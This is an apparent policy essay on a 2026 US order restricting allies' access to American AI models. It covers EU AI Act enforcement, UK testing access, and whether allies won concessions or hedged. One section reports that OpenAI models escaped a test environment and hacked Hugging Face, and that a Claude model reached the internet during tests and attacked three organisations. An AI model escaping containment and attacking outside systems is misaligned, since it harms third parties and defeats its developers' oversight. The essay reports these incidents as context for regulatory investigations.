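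The Dutch could more easily stop helping the United States against China. *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026) describes how American pressure has kept ASML's best machines out of China. Congress is now considering the MATCH Act, which aims to stop ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling China less advanced machines as well. If the Dutch and Japanese governments resisted, their companies would keep those sales, but China's chip industry would grow stronger and the two governments would quarrel with Washington. China might retaliate by withholding rare-earth metals if they helped.

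AISI could easily stop telling American developers what its tests find, but they would then have less reason to give it new models, and British officials would know less about the dangers. Offering its testing expertise in exchange for access works better than threatening to withhold it.

Europe also has trouble combining its assets. The Dutch government decides on licences for ASML's exports, while the European Commission enforces the EU's rules on AI models. Neither can promise the other's cooperation in a bargain with Washington. Farrell similarly thinks the EU's mix of national and joint powers makes it harder for the EU to use chokepoints.

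### The EU's power over models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's obligations on makers of general-purpose AI models. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents and loss of control among these risks.

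Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through programming interfaces or other means, including source code. *Article 93* lets it ask a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. If the second half only matched that, 3% of the year's revenue would be about $980 million.

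#### What the powers can and cannot secure

Britain's AISI relies on developers to grant access voluntarily, but the European Commission can demand it. Draft procedural rules would let the Commission specify the kind of access, which could include the weights and the machines that host the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The restricted model Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic kept from AISI, has the same weights as Fable 5.1, which was on general sale. The Commission might therefore be able to demand internal access to Fable 5.1 and examine the abilities that its safeguards hide.

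The US government could still intervene, because sending the weights to Brussels would be an export and BIS could require a licence for it. Anthropic would then face contradictory demands from two governments. The Commission might avoid the problem by testing the model on Anthropic's computers, though a broad order like the one in June would cover such testing too.

The EU's powers also don't help a customer who has lost access. The Commission can stop a sale or punish a seller, but it can't make Anthropic sell a model that Washington has told it to withhold. If the Commission removed Claude from the European market in retaliation, European users would suffer much as they did in June. A fine avoids that harm, because the developer can pay it and keep selling.

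Enforcement is also slow, and the European Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for it, has too few staff to make full use of its authority to examine models. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the office had 140 staff before the powers took effect, 40 of whom worked on safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission (2026) expects a new European centre of expertise for evaluating models to start work only in 2027.

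#### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The first serious use of these powers concerns AI agents that broke out of tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. By 26 August the Commission had sent questions about safety, security and training to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

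OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

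Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before its maker puts it on the market or into service, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have no power to punish the companies, even if they ran the tests badly.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act may apply once a company uses a system internally, or once somebody in the EU uses its output. On that view, the exemption would not cover a model that the company's staff already used for everyday work. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before the sale.

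The Act's exemption for work before release does not cover tests "in real-world conditions". *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this phrase means a planned, temporary test outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. An agent's accidental escape fits that definition poorly, even if the agent hacks a real company. Timing is probably a better argument against the exemption, which would be much harder to claim if either company had already released the model when it ran the test.

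The investigations concern the breaches, and there is no sign that the Commission planned them in response to the American restrictions. It also sent its first questions to European and Asian companies. But a large fine on Anthropic would add to the tension between the two sides. Farrell compares such disputes to a security dilemma, in which each government's efforts to protect itself make the others feel threatened and respond in kind.

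### What customers and governments did after June

There are no good public figures on how many foreign customers left American models because of the order. Anthropic's published revenue for the first half of 2026 can't be used to work out the number, because the period ended on 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls. There is also no public count of contracts that moved to European or Chinese suppliers.

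The clearest example of actual behaviour suggests continued dependence. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, kept negotiating for Mythos after the June order and had access to Mythos 5 by September. But one agency's decision is weak evidence about the market, and no European supplier offered a model as good at finding software flaws.

Governments' statements offer evidence for both answers. Four days after the order, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The Commission had already warned that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Both statements asked the United States for better treatment without making any threats.

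By July, Virkkunen was asking for access to the strongest cyber models while also planning for the possibility of losing it. In her *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she said that Europeans must be able to use these models, but that Europe "cannot rely only on non-European solutions" for its security. She promised a blueprint for deciding which European organisations should get restricted models and on what terms, and a secure platform for testing them by the end of 2026. These plans are meant to make using foreign models safer, and her remarks announced no rule on which models public bodies may buy.

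New public spending is also weak evidence of a reaction to the order, because Britain and the EU had already planned their main programmes, though the order may have made those programmes easier to defend. In July the British technology secretary expressed a wish for domestic frontier models, which was a clearer change of position, but the government has not funded one.

SC Media UK reports that security leaders are now wary of depending on hosted AI. It quotes Mayur Upadhyaya, chief executive of the software company APIContext, who thinks firms should plan for losing a model as they do for losing a cloud provider. The advice is sensible, but it comes from people who sell or advise on technology, and it doesn't show how many firms have bought a substitute or practised using one.

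### Did restriction win concessions or teach partners to hedge?

Supporters of restriction can point out that customers have not publicly left in large numbers. Allied governments responded by asking for exemptions and a place on a list of trusted partners, which gave the US administration something new to grant. The administration also obtained promises from Anthropic of earlier access and faster reports of faults, and OpenAI limited a release at the administration's request.

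Washington might keep this influence without cutting anyone off. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the June order points towards "capability tiering", in which countries receive different versions of the same American systems. A British company with a slightly weaker model would have less reason to leave than one with no model, and the British government would still have reason to seek the better version.

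The June order showed that the United States had power over its allies, but not that it could use that power to gain much from them. The known concessions came from American companies, which the administration could already pressure. No allied government has publicly given up anything in return for access, and Britain had not visibly changed its policy when the administration reportedly let developers share unreleased models with AISI again in October.

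The opposing reading is that the order led partners to hedge by preparing to do without American models while they keep buying them. Farrell and Newman's theory makes this plausible, but the evidence so far is mostly speeches and plans. Hedging is also hard to detect in sales figures, because a hospital that tests an open-weight substitute while still paying for Claude is recorded like any other customer. The next order would hurt that hospital less, so the United States would have less influence over it even though sales had not fallen.

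Restricting allies may strengthen American influence at first and weaken it later. An ally with no substitute for American models might make a concession this year, then spend the next five years building one so that it never has to concede again. Public bodies also sign contracts that last for years, so a decision made in the summer of 2026 might not affect spending until 2027 or later.

Better spending figures would help to separate them, provided the figures accounted for price and quality. Chinese open-weight models have become both cheap and good, so some customers would have switched to them anyway. American firms are a useful comparison because a ban on foreigners threatens them less. As an invented example, suppose the share of AI spending that goes to non-American models rises in a year from 10% to 20% among European firms and from 10% to 18% among American ones. Fear of another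 cut-off would then explain at most about two of the ten percentage points of the European increase.

Contracts would show hedging that does not appear in spending figures. Demands from European hospitals and ministries for shorter terms, a second supplier or a yearly test of a substitute would probably mean that the order had changed their behaviour, while long contracts with a single American supplier would probably mean that it had not.

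The chip-equipment dispute tests whether restricting allies' access to American models wins concessions from them. If the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to tighter limits on sales to China in exchange for guaranteed access, the United States would have gained something valuable from restriction. If they refused and cited the treatment of allies in June, restriction would have made cooperation against China harder.

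Another cut-off would provide the most direct evidence of whether an ally has hedged successfully. When access was cut off in June, Downing Street officials spent the weekend telephoning Washington to ask for an exemption. A government with a tested substitute could spend that weekend moving its services over and negotiate with less urgency.
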